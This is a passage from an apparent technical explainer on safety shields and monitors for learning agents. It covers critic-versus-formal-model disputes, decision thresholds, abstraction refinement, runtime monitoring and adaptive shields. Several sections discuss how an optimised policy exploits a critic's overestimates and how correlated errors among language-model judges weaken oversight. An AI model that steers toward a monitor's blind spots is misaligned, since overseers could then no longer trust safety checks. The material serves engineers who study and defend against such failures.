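The researchers have no algorithm that directly produces a saturated shield, but they can approximate such a shield. They start with one that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of past choices and permit each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. If the shortcut at A comes first, it uses up all the risk the limit allows.

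The shield can also learn during operation, as long as it updates only between runs. If it updated partway through a run and reset to its original version before each new run, it would allow the shortcut at A on runs that went to A and the shortcut at B on runs that went to B. Each version of the shield would be safe on its own, but the drone would crash 10% of the time.

On a drone-delivery grid, a reckless agent crashed 24% of the time. With a crash limit of 20%, the shield built from logs reduced the crash rate to 20% and permitted 66% of the agent's actions, while the classical shield permitted 21%. A more cautious agent crashed 1.4% of the time, within a 5% limit. The shield still blocked about 14% of its actions, probably because it permits a risky choice only after a history that appears in the log, and many histories were missing from the log.

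Two sound shields can use the same model and the same limit and still disagree about whether to allow the shortcut at B. If one forbids it, the prohibition reflects how that shield divided the budget, and the shortcut at B may be no more dangerous than the one at A.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their robust shields permit every safe policy. The likely reason this doesn't contradict the theorem is that, with each action, their agent must also give the shield a risk budget for every state that might come next. Before the wind blows, the drone could assign 10% to A and nothing to B, which averages 5%. The shield can then use these budgets to determine which shortcut to permit.

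### Hazards the model leaves out

A formal model can also permit unsafe actions, because its proof covers only the events in the model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that data alone can't show that a transition is impossible, however many times it fails to occur. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1% and an action has had the same result in 368 trials, a 95% interval puts the probability of any other result below 1%, which rules it out under the assumption. But if the real hazard occurs once in a thousand trials, the assumption is false and the model may omit the hazard.

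A filter can also meet its error target on average while missing it for one kind of hazard. The filter on the ordinary world model accepted 1.8% of all hazards in the maze, within its 2% target, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, because its latent contained almost no information about the block. In the 600 pairs of scenes, it refused the action in both scenes 484 times and accepted it in both 116 times. The missing information therefore made the filter overconservative in some places and unsafe in others.

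Guarantees may also be weaker than they sound. Scarbro and Mangal's shield can require each action to be safe with a probability of at least 95%, but over 20 steps this guarantees only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of staying safe throughout, though the actual chance may be much higher. The guarantee also applies to a simplified model with a finite number of states. For pole balancing, they divided position, speed, angle and rate of turn into just three ranges each. Applying the guarantee to a real pole would need a separate proof.

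### Wrong predictions and wrong objectives

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes two errors that can lead to the same accident. In one, the rule covers the hazard but the model predicts it wrongly. In the other, the rule leaves the hazard out, though the predictions may be perfect. To tell them apart, one can ask whether correct predictions would change the verdict. If the car is on ice, using the true braking figure would make the model forbid more states. But if a lorry behind the car can't stop in time, correct predictions might not change the verdict, because a specification that covers only the obstacle ahead will permit hard braking even if the model predicts the lorry's path exactly.

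A specification can also address the right harm but limit it in the wrong way. Wang and colleagues point out that a limit on average cost allows a few very severe outcomes as long as the rest are mild, whereas a rule that applies to every run does not. A planner may therefore meet the average limit and still cause the harm its designers wanted to prevent.

The distinction between wrong predictions and wrong objectives also applies when a model forbids safe states. An overly pessimistic braking figure is a wrong prediction, which measurements can correct. The two-metre rule is a wrong objective in a parking space. A thousand safe manoeuvres would show that breaking the rule does no harm there, but someone would still have to decide whether to change it.

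## What does the disagreement itself tell us, before any test?

Suppose the critic rates a logged state as safe but the formal model forbids it, and nobody has yet run a rollout or checked a witness. The probability that the state is unsafe then depends on how often each is wrong and on how common unsafe states are.

### How likely is a disputed state to be unsafe?

The calculation needs five quantities:

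- p is the share of all states that are unsafe.
- m is the critic's *miss rate*, the share of unsafe states that it rates as safe.
- s is the formal model's detection rate, the share of unsafe states that it forbids.
- c is the share of safe states that the critic rates as safe.
- f is the formal model's false-alarm rate, the share of safe states that it forbids.

An unsafe state is disputed if the critic misses it and the model catches it. If the two err independently, such states make up a share pms of the total. A safe state is disputed if the critic correctly passes it and the model wrongly forbids it, and these make up a share (1 − p)cf. Therefore

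P(unsafe, given a dispute) = pms / (pms + (1 − p)cf).

Here are two hypothetical examples with 10,000 states each. In both, the formal model forbids every unsafe state (s = 1) but also 15% of safe states (f = 0.15), and the critic passes 95% of safe states (c = 0.95).

| | Routine operation (p = 0.05, m = 0.1) | Optimised policy (p = 0.3, m = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | 500 | 3,000 |
| Disputed and unsafe | 50 | 1,800 |
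| Safe states | 9,500 | 7,000 |
| Disputed and safe | 1,354 | 998 |
| Share of disputed states that are unsafe | 3.6% | 64% |

In routine operation, most disputes are false alarms. A disputed state is even a little less likely to be unsafe than an average state (3.6% against 5%). The reason is easier to see with odds:

odds of unsafe = p/(1 − p) × m/c × s/f.

The model's prohibition multiplies the odds that a state is unsafe by 1/0.15, or 6.7, but the critic's safe rating divides them by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. A policy trained to score well steers towards states that the critic overrates, which raises m and may also raise p if those states are more dangerous. With the optimised policy, the safe rating divides the odds by only 1.6. Raising only p, to 0.3, would make 23% of disputed states unsafe, and raising only m, to 0.6, would make 18% of them unsafe.

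The formal model is the same in both examples, so engineers who learned during routine operation that 96% of disputes were false alarms would badly misjudge the disputes that arise after further training. They might notice that the share of disputed states had doubled, from 14% to 28%, but a faulty sensor that raised the model's false-alarm rate could cause the same increase.

A more precise formal model also makes each dispute more likely to involve an unsafe state. If f fell from 15% to 1% in routine operation, disputes would be much rarer, but 36% of them would involve unsafe states.

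### When both sides make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the critic and the model err independently, given whether a state is safe. Among unsafe states, the model must be as likely to catch those the critic misses as those the critic catches, and a similar condition applies to safe states. If the errors aren't independent, the formula still works, but engineers have to measure s and f only among states that the critic passes.

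Medical testing shows how much shared errors can matter. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers. If the errors were independent, the two tests together should detect 99% of cancers, but they still detected only 90% because the second missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect is general. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first.

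A critic and a formal model can share errors in this way if engineers fit both to the same dry-road recordings. Suppose that in routine operation the model catches only 90% of the 500 unsafe states, and the critic misses 50. If the errors are independent, the model catches 45 of those 50, and both pass the other five. If the model misses exactly the same 50, all of them pass without a dispute and every dispute that does occur is a false alarm, so disputes look more harmless even though agreement is more dangerous.

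Shared caution, by contrast, raises the share of disputed states that are unsafe. If the model forbids every safe state that the critic also rejects, fewer of its false alarms become disputes. With a model that catches every unsafe state, the share would then rise from 3.6% to 5% in routine operation, and from 64% to 72% with the optimised policy.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two checkers wrongly accept shares a and b of bad cases, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept

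ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

In one study, 15 open-weight language models judged true and false claims. The average correlation was 0.25 between the models' text answers and 0.28 between *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. If two models each miss 10% of unsafe states, a correlation of 0.28 raises the share that both miss to 3.5%, from 1% if their misses were independent. About 18 of the 500 unsafe states would then go undisputed instead of five. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

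These figures are for pairs of language models, and a proof and a neural network probably share fewer errors than two language models do. But the figures would be relevant if one language model wrote the formal specification and another acted as the critic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their errors become more similar.

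Shared errors also make it hard to measure the inputs to the formula. Estimates are biased if engineers investigate only the disputes and assume that agreed verdicts are right. Medical researchers call the equivalent procedure *discrepancy analysis*, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review, notes that it is usually not recommended because of this bias. In the example where both sides miss the same 50 states, engineers would investigate 1,354 disputes, find only false alarms, and conclude that the critic never misses anything. They also need to check a random sample of the states that both sides pass, including states that the current policy reaches, since a miss rate measured before optimisation may be far too low. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for panels of language-model judges, because the judges' scores alone can't reveal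 an error that all of them share.

### How small does the probability have to be?

A 3.6% chance that a state is unsafe may sound low enough to side with the critic. Whether it is depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that going ahead brings a gain G if all is well and a loss H if it ends in failure, while refusing brings neither. If q is the probability of harm, going ahead is worth (1 − q)G − qH on average. This is positive only if

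q < G/(G + H).

If H is a thousand times G, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Assuming for now that every unsafe state ends in failure, even the 3.6% case is about 36 times over the limit, so the system should refuse until someone has tested the state. Refusing in every dispute can therefore be right even though nearly all of them are false alarms. Going ahead at 3.6% is worthwhile only if H is less than about 27 times G. With the other inputs unchanged, the critic's miss rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.27% to bring the risk under the limit.

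Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat an uncertain diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the classic answer by Pauker and Kassirer, which is to treat if the probability of disease exceeds

harm/(harm + benefit),

where the harm is that of treating a healthy person and the benefit is that of treating a sick one. Refusing a disputed action corresponds to treatment. Its benefit is the loss H it prevents, and its harm is the gain G it gives up.

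Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice, once in the probability and again in the payoff. Leaving a risk out is just as easy here, because an unrecoverable state doesn't always lead to failure. If only one unsafe state in fifty ends in a crash, a 3.6% chance of being in one means a 0.07% chance of a crash, which is below the 0.1% limit. Engineers should include this factor of one in fifty exactly once, in either q or H.

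Refusing can also cause a loss, R, which changes the limit to (G + R)/(G + H). For a car on a motorway, refusing might mean an emergency stop in front of other traffic. If the resulting loss is 50 times the gain from driving on, the limit rises to about 5%, and the 3.6% case falls below it.

When a test is available, the system can test first as well as go ahead or refuse. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the single limit into two, with testing as the best choice between the two limits. In the simplest case, the test is always right and reduces the payoff by T. Testing first is then worth (1 − q)G − T, because the system goes ahead only if the state turns out to be safe. This is better than going ahead untested if q > T/H, and better than refusing if q < 1 − T/G. If T is a tenth of G and H is a thousand times G, testing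 is the best option for any q between 0.01% and 90%, which includes both the 3.6% and the 64% case. An imperfect test is worth using over a narrower range.

### When a critic disagrees with a learned model

So far, the calculation gives every dispute in the same setting the same probability. One measurement that can separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones comes from agents that learn both a value function and a model of their environment. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that such an agent can estimate the value of a state in several ways. It can use the critic's estimate V(s) directly, or it can use the model to predict k steps ahead, add up the predicted rewards, and use the critic only for the state it expects to reach:

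V_k(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s_k).

If the model and the critic were both exactly right, every k would give the same average value. The spread between the estimates, measured as a standard deviation, is called *model-value inconsistency*. Suppose the critic gives the car at 35 metres a value of 10. The one-step estimate is 9, but the three-step estimate is −50 because the model predicts a crash by then. The wide spread shows that the model and the critic can't both be right about this state.

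Filos and colleagues first tested the method on a five-by-five grid, leaving every visit to one corner out of the training data. Inconsistency was higher in that corner than in the cells the agent had visited. They then trained an agent on five video games from Procgen, a suite that can generate new levels. Inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on unseen ones. As the agent trained on more levels, inconsistency on the unseen levels fell and the agent's scores there improved. These results come from three runs per condition.

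The method also helped an agent act cautiously. When the researchers raised the chance of a random move in the grid from 10% to 50%, a policy that avoided inconsistent states still performed well.

High inconsistency means that the model, the critic or both are wrong, but it doesn't show which. The spread would be just as wide if the critic were right and the model's braking figure were too low. In a dispute, inconsistency is mainly useful for suggesting which inputs to the formula to trust. A critic's miss rate on familiar states probably understates its miss rate on unfamiliar ones, so a dispute with high inconsistency calls for a higher m.

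Low inconsistency is weaker evidence, because a model and a critic trained on the same dry roads can agree and both be wrong about ice. Some training methods encourage agreement. Dreamer, another agent in the study, trains its critic only on the model's predictions, so the critic learns to match the model whether or not the model is accurate. Khan and Šiljak (2026) found in *Nothing to Disagree About* that disagreement among several predictors failed to detect a slippery floor. They mention model-value inconsistency as a possible alternative but did not test it.

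The method doesn't transfer directly to a formal safety model, whose worst-case prediction can differ from a critic's average even if both are correct.

### A formal model that may be perfect

The examples with s = 1 assumed that the formal model catches every unsafe state. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to reason when this is only probable. The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

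For two complex systems, multiplying the failure rates is a mistake, because some situations are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different kind of probability for the simple system. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system A fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and let p_B be the probability that the simple system B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. Then

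P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Both systems can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. We cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about its whole design, so it doesn't change the probability that A will fail in this particular emergency. We can therefore multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect.

This works if p_A and p_B are known, but assessors have to estimate them, and a misunderstanding of the safety requirements could make both systems wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common faults, which gives

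P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates, assuming no common fault. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both systems until P_A and P_B are 10⁻⁴ would still leave it at about 10⁻⁵, because common faults now account for nearly all of it.

A shielded agent has a similar structure if an action needs approval from both the critic (A) and the formal model (B). If the critic misses 10% of unsafe states and the formal model has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that an unsafe state gets past both is at most about 0.1%. If optimisation raises the critic's miss rate to 60%, the bound rises to 0.6%.

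But optimisation may also violate the proof's assumption that the situations A faces don't depend on whether B has a flaw. Training a policy behind a shield could lead it repeatedly into a gap in the formal model. The critic would then face more difficult states because the formal model was imperfect, and multiplying the probabilities could understate the risk.

The bound also covers only dangers that both sides miss, so a shield that blocked everything would count as perfect in this sense. In their separate analysis of false alarms, Littlewood and Rushby give a simple checker credit only if it might never raise an unnecessary one. A formal model known to forbid 15% of safe states fails that condition, so the possibility that it catches every danger is no evidence that a particular prohibition is correct.

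Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents that show why both kinds of error matter. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but the rule it checked was wrong. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A simple monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both of the more sophisticated fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

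## How can the formal model's prohibition be tested?

A formal model forbids a state because its assumptions lead from there to a failure. To test the prohibition, engineers have to find out whether that failure could really happen and, if not, which assumption is to blame. They can do this in five steps:

1. Extract the witness, the course of events that ends in failure according to the model.
2. Replay it in a simulator that is more faithful than the formal model, or on a test track.
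3. Classify it. The witness is *real* if the events are possible in the conditions the system has to handle and the failure then follows. Otherwise it is *spurious*.
4. If the witness is real, keep the prohibition. If it is spurious, find the assumption or simplification that produced it.
5. Refine that part of the model and repeat the proof. If the new proof still forbids the state, extract a new witness and start again.

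For the car at 35 metres, one crash under full braking at 4 m/s² is a sufficient witness, because the model has no steering and full braking is the best the car can do. If the car could also swerve, a single crash would show only that one choice fails. The witness would then have to cover every manoeuvre, for example by including another driver who closes whichever gap the car heads for.

The replay has to show that the failure follows from the events, not that the events can happen. If engineers limit braking on the simulated road to 4 m/s², the car crashes in any accurate simulator, which confirms the arithmetic. If they simulate only dry roads, the car stops, but this doesn't show that real roads are always dry. Someone has to measure the roads the car has to handle to find out whether braking on them can fall to 4 m/s².

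### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

This loop comes from hardware verification. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed it in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) for chip designs with too many states to check directly. Their program groups states together and checks the smaller, abstract model that results. If even one state in a group can move to a state in another group, the abstract model allows the move between those groups. The abstract model can therefore do everything the real design can do, and usually more. If the abstract model never fails, neither does the design. But a failure in the abstract model may depend on a sequence of moves that the design can't make.

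The paper's example is a traffic light that should always return to red. The real light cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red, but the abstraction merges green and yellow into "go". Because green leads to yellow, the abstract model allows a step from "go" to "go", so it also allows a light that stays on "go" forever. The program checks this witness against the real light. The sequence red, go, go matches red, green, yellow, but a third "go" has no match because yellow leads to red. The witness is therefore spurious, and splitting "go" into green and yellow removes it.

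Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can find it in every case. Their program uses a faster method that gives a good enough split. On a Fujitsu design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), it found a subtle error after three refinements. Two other model checkers had been unable to verify the design.

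The same thing can happen with the car if a model puts all speeds from 10 to 20 m/s and all distances from 30 to 40 metres in one group. With braking of 4 m/s², the model has to forbid the whole group, because a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop. This also forbids a car at 13 m/s and 35 metres, though it needs only 21 metres. The witness starts at 20 m/s, so it doesn't apply to the slower car. If engineers split the group at 15 m/s, the model can permit the lower half, where no car needs more than about 28 metres.

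Splitting a group can't make a sound model unsound, because it adds no claim about the world. Engineers need evidence to raise the braking figure from 4 to 6 m/s², since that change does add a claim. Splitting can't lift the prohibition on the car at 20 m/s and 35 metres, because that prohibition comes from the braking figure.

A chip's detailed model is the design itself, so the program can check a witness against all the real states in each group. For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, Clarke and colleagues showed that the process always ends with either a real witness or a proof. A driving simulator is only another approximation, and each replay is one run with particular settings, so replays give weaker evidence about cars than these checks give about chips.

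### When the predicted failure doesn't happen

A failed replay removes one witness, but it doesn't prove the state safe, because other witnesses may remain. Suppose the car's model also allows for brakes that respond half a second late. Engineers establish that the road always permits braking of at least 6 m/s², so the witness that assumes braking at 4 m/s² is spurious. But with late brakes, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and needs another 33 to stop, so it still hits the obstacle. Only a new proof covering all the remaining possibilities can justify lifting the prohibition.

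In an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, a predicted danger didn't appear. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic on flat ground to predict whether the robot would avoid failure over a fixed number of steps, then tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. One version of their shield used a *nominal model*, the simulator's standard physics, to predict the robot's next state, which the critic then scored. For about 15 steps in one run, the scores of the predicted states fell sharply, to as low as about 0.5, while the states the robot reached scored close to 1. The shield unnecessarily corrected the robot's actions during this period.

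The same critic scored the predicted and actual states, so the gap came from the nominal model's predictions. The comparison can therefore help locate errors in an environment model. It doesn't prove that the robot was safe, because the critic could have overrated the states the robot reached. The nominal model was also a simulator without a safety proof, so the case is an example of a wrong environment model, not a refuted proof.

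Ju and colleagues warn that the same kind of mismatch can hide an imminent failure. Engineers who discover such a false alarm should therefore correct the prediction, not just make the shield less strict. The researchers' solution was a critic that scores the state and action directly, without the nominal model. It did better when the robot was pushed, but worse when random errors in the robot's actions were frequent.

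### Finding the assumption that decides the case

To find out which assumption matters, engineers can vary one at a time and calculate where the verdict changes. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the braking u that the car needs to stop within distance d:

u ≥ v²/(2d) = 20²/(2 × 35) ≈ 5.7 m/s².

They can do the same for the model's other assumptions:

| Assumption | Value in the model | Value at which the state becomes safe |
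|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed braking | 4 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Distance to the obstacle | 35 m | 50 m |
| Speed of the car | 20 m/s | 16.7 m/s |
| Speed of the obstacle away from the car | 0 m/s | 3.3 m/s |

The distance reading would have to be wrong by 15 metres to change the verdict, or the speed reading by 3.3 m/s. Both errors are unlikely with working sensors. If the obstacle is a parked lorry, it won't be moving. The remaining uncertainty is braking, which ranges from 3 m/s² on ice to 8 m/s² on dry roads in this example. The dispute between the critic and the model therefore depends on whether the brakes can always deliver 5.7 m/s² on this road, which can be measured.

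The deciding value can change when several assumptions are uncertain at once. If the true speed is 20.5 m/s and the true distance is 34 metres, the car needs braking of 6.2 m/s². If the readings are exact but the brakes respond half a second late, only 25 metres remain for braking and the car needs 8 m/s², which would leave no margin even on a dry road. Engineers should therefore recalculate the deciding value with the other uncertainties included before they choose what to measure.

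Engineers also need to decide which roads the answer has to cover. A nearby brake test may settle the dispute about one road on one day. Changing the model for every road requires a lower limit that holds across all of them, not an average. If 59 randomly chosen roads all allow braking at 5.7 m/s², engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of roads fall short. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one road in a thousand falls short would take about 3,000 tests. If one road in fifty is slippery, there is a 30% chance that 59 tests will miss every slippery road.

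### Checking the assumptions during operation

Conditions can change after testing, so engineers also need to check the model's assumptions while the system is running. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving these checks from a formal model and proving them correct.

Their example is a water tank with level x and capacity m, whose controller acts at least once every ε seconds. The tank can't overflow if the controller keeps the net inflow at or below (m − x)/ε. One check compares the controller's choice with this limit. Another, the *model monitor*, compares the change in the water level with what the model allows. If a 100-litre tank contains 90 litres and the controller chooses a net inflow of 1 litre per second for two seconds, the level should rise to 92 litres. If it reaches 93, the model is wrong about this tank, perhaps because a valve is leaking.

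If the observations fit the model, the safety proof applies to the current run. If they don't, the system switches to a fallback action. Mitsch and Platzer note that the fallback can guarantee safety only if there is a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. The fallback also has to start early enough. If the car first detects poor grip at 35 metres, the fallback of full braking is already too late.

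This kind of monitoring is better at finding assumptions that are too optimistic than ones that are too pessimistic. For example, braking at 8 m/s² is consistent with an assumption of "at least 4 m/s²", so the car could drive on dry roads for years without the monitor reporting a problem with that figure.

When an observation contradicts an assumption, correcting the model often makes the shield stricter. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) automated this correction in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* and tested it in the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has a limited oxygen supply. In the original model, the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but during testing the rate rose to two. The program detected the change, added the faster rate to the model and built a new shield. The submarine ran out of oxygen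 in every evaluation episode with the original shield and in none with the new one.

Sometimes no shield can satisfy the original specification under the corrected assumptions. In another of the paper's examples, a mine's pump has to run when the water is high but stay off when there is methane, because of the risk of an explosion. The original model assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, the program weakened the first rule, so that high water required pumping only when there was no methane. The repaired shield complied with the weakened rule in every evaluation episode, but this doesn't show that weakening the rule was the right choice. That choice depended on a judgement that pumping in methane was the greater danger, and a test of the model can't determine who has the authority to make it.

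### Learning with several proved models

A formal model can permit more if observations can rule out its most pessimistic assumptions. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It compares the last action and its result with each model, and discards the models that the result contradicts.
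2. It lists the actions that every remaining model permits.
3. It chooses one of these actions, using any reinforcement learning method.
4. It carries out the action, observes the new state and reward, and updates the learner.

Suppose there are three models of a road, in which full braking slows a car by exactly 3, 4 or 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car would need 67, 50 or 25 metres to stop. At 80 metres from an obstacle, all three models permit half a second of full braking, after which the predicted speed is 18.5, 18 or 16 m/s. If the speed falls to 16 m/s, only the third model matches the result. The car is now 71 metres from the obstacle and, according to this model, needs 16 metres to stop. Without the brake test, it would have had to treat the road as icy and assume braking of only 3 m/s².

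Coasting would not have helped, because all three models predict the same result. Fulton and Platzer therefore provide an active version of the algorithm, which sometimes requires a permitted action that can rule out a model. If every wrong model can be ruled out this way from every state, only the accurate one eventually remains.

Under the safety theorem, every state the system reaches is safe if the initial set contains an accurate model. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the algorithm never discards it. The system therefore takes only actions that the accurate model permits, and that model's proof shows that these actions are safe. The theorem also assumes that the remaining models always share at least one permitted action.

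Choosing the initial models involves a trade-off between accuracy and ease of testing. A model that assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² is likely to be accurate, but no brake test on a dry road will refute it, so it will continue to forbid the disputed state. A model that assumes exactly 8 m/s² is easy to test, but real braking will rarely match it exactly. A range such as 7 to 8.5 m/s² may work better. All these models would still be wrong if there were ice between the place where the car tested its brakes and the obstacle.

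Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. An unknown factor multiplied the acceleration the controller requested. This factor could change between episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new algorithm had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method called Justified Speculative Control. It also collected more reward. But the experiment assumed that the initial set of models included the true one, so it doesn't show how often engineers would include it in practice.

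When engineers refine a model, they may be able to reuse its proof. Fulton and Platzer describe a proof that a car is safe if its distance from an obstacle exceeds v²/(2B), where v is the car's speed and B is its braking rate. Because the proof works for any positive B, engineers can replace B with a measured value in both the model and the proof, though the measurement still has to be right.

### Shields that relax as measurements arrive

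*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to quantities that a system has to estimate during operation. The proofs contain symbols for the upper or lower limits on these quantities, and the shield updates the limits as measurements arrive. The proofs also have to show that tighter limits never make a permitted state forbidden, because otherwise a system could end up in a forbidden state just by learning something new.

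One of their examples is a train on a track with unknown slopes. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s² on level ground. The steepest downhill slope would reduce this to 0.8 m/s², so a fixed shield must allow 250 metres for stopping. Measurements then show that the slope at the train's position reduces braking by at most 0.05 m/s². If the slope's effect can change by no more than 0.0002 m/s² per metre of track, it can grow by at most 0.05 m/s² over those 250 metres. Braking is therefore at least 0.9 m/s², and the train can stop within about 222 metres. For a car, a similar limit on how quickly grip can change would determine how far ahead a brake test remains useful, although a sudden patch of ice might break that limit.

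Because the measurements are noisy, each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The shield deducts this chance from a fixed *safety budget*, ε. Feng and colleagues prove that a run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the model's other assumptions hold. When the budget runs out, the shield stops using noisy measurements to tighten its limits, but the guarantee still holds. The agent can choose which measurements to combine, but only before seeing their values. Otherwise, it could select the measurements with the most favourable errors, much as a policy selects actions whose values a critic overestimates.

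They compared the adaptive shield with a fixed version and with no shield:

| Task | Return without a shield (training crashes) | Return with a fixed shield | Return with an adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 (111) | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on tracks with irregular slopes | 10.0 (103) | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 (326) | −5.0 | 4.2 |
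| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 (987) | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, in training or testing. On the irregular tracks, the fixed shield reduced return by 4.2 points, and the adaptive shield recovered 3.3 of them. The robot failed to learn the bridge task with a fixed shield, but with an adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

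The safety budget was 0.001 in total for the train on the hill and one in ten million per episode for the other tasks. Over 10,000 episodes, the per-episode budget allows at most a 0.1% chance of any violation. As with cruise control, this guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, such as the maximum slope and the size of the measurement errors.

### When a prohibition prevents its own test

A shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would show a prohibition to be unnecessary. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using shields that are given the possible transitions but have to learn their probabilities. Like the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the standard version assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data, but the program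 collects the data during training and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if its worst-case risk of failure over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

This shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from one that the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent never gathers the data needed to tell them apart. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. When they limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five simulated environments.

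The adaptive shields usually led to about as many violations during training as a shield built from the true probabilities. But safety could be expensive. In one environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. These are the averages for the final policies over 100 repetitions:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
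| Built from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive | 8.3 | 3.9% |

The adaptive shield was about as safe as the one built from the true probabilities, but its agent earned less than half as much reward.

Assuming the worst about unfamiliar states can also make a system less safe. In an aircraft task, the shield had more data about the agent's imperfect early route, so it rated that route as safer than less explored ones. It then kept the agent there, even though a safer route might have existed. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% threshold, and the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule.

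The agent's safety also depended on the shield's time horizon. At a crossroads, the agent could take a safe road or a more rewarding one with a delayed risk. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it took the riskier road and failed in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of at least 100 steps, it took the safe road and never failed. Engineers who replay a witness for too short a time could likewise mistake a delayed failure for a spurious one.

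Trying blocked actions at random is acceptable in a simulator, but a real car that overrides its shield at 35 metres may crash. Fulton and Platzer's approach is safer because it tests the brakes at 80 metres, where every candidate model permits it. If no permitted action can show which model is correct, engineers have to test the forbidden action in a simulator or on a closed track, or leave the prohibition in place.

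## How can the critic's safe rating be tested?

Engineers can also test the critic's rating in a simulator or on a closed track by putting the system in the disputed state, running a policy from there and seeing whether the system fails. If the rating describes one particular policy, they should run that policy. If the question is whether the state is recoverable, they should run the best backup policy they have, which for the car at 35 metres is full braking from the first moment.

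### What a rollout proves

One failure shows that the policy is unsafe, but not necessarily that the state is. Suppose the backup policy brakes half a second late on a damp road that allows 7 m/s². The car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and needs another 29 to stop, so it crashes. A policy that braked at once would have stopped with 6 metres to spare. To show that the state is unsafe, engineers need a witness that covers every policy. A single failure may not even refute the critic, since a predicted failure rate of 2% implies about one failure in every fifty runs.

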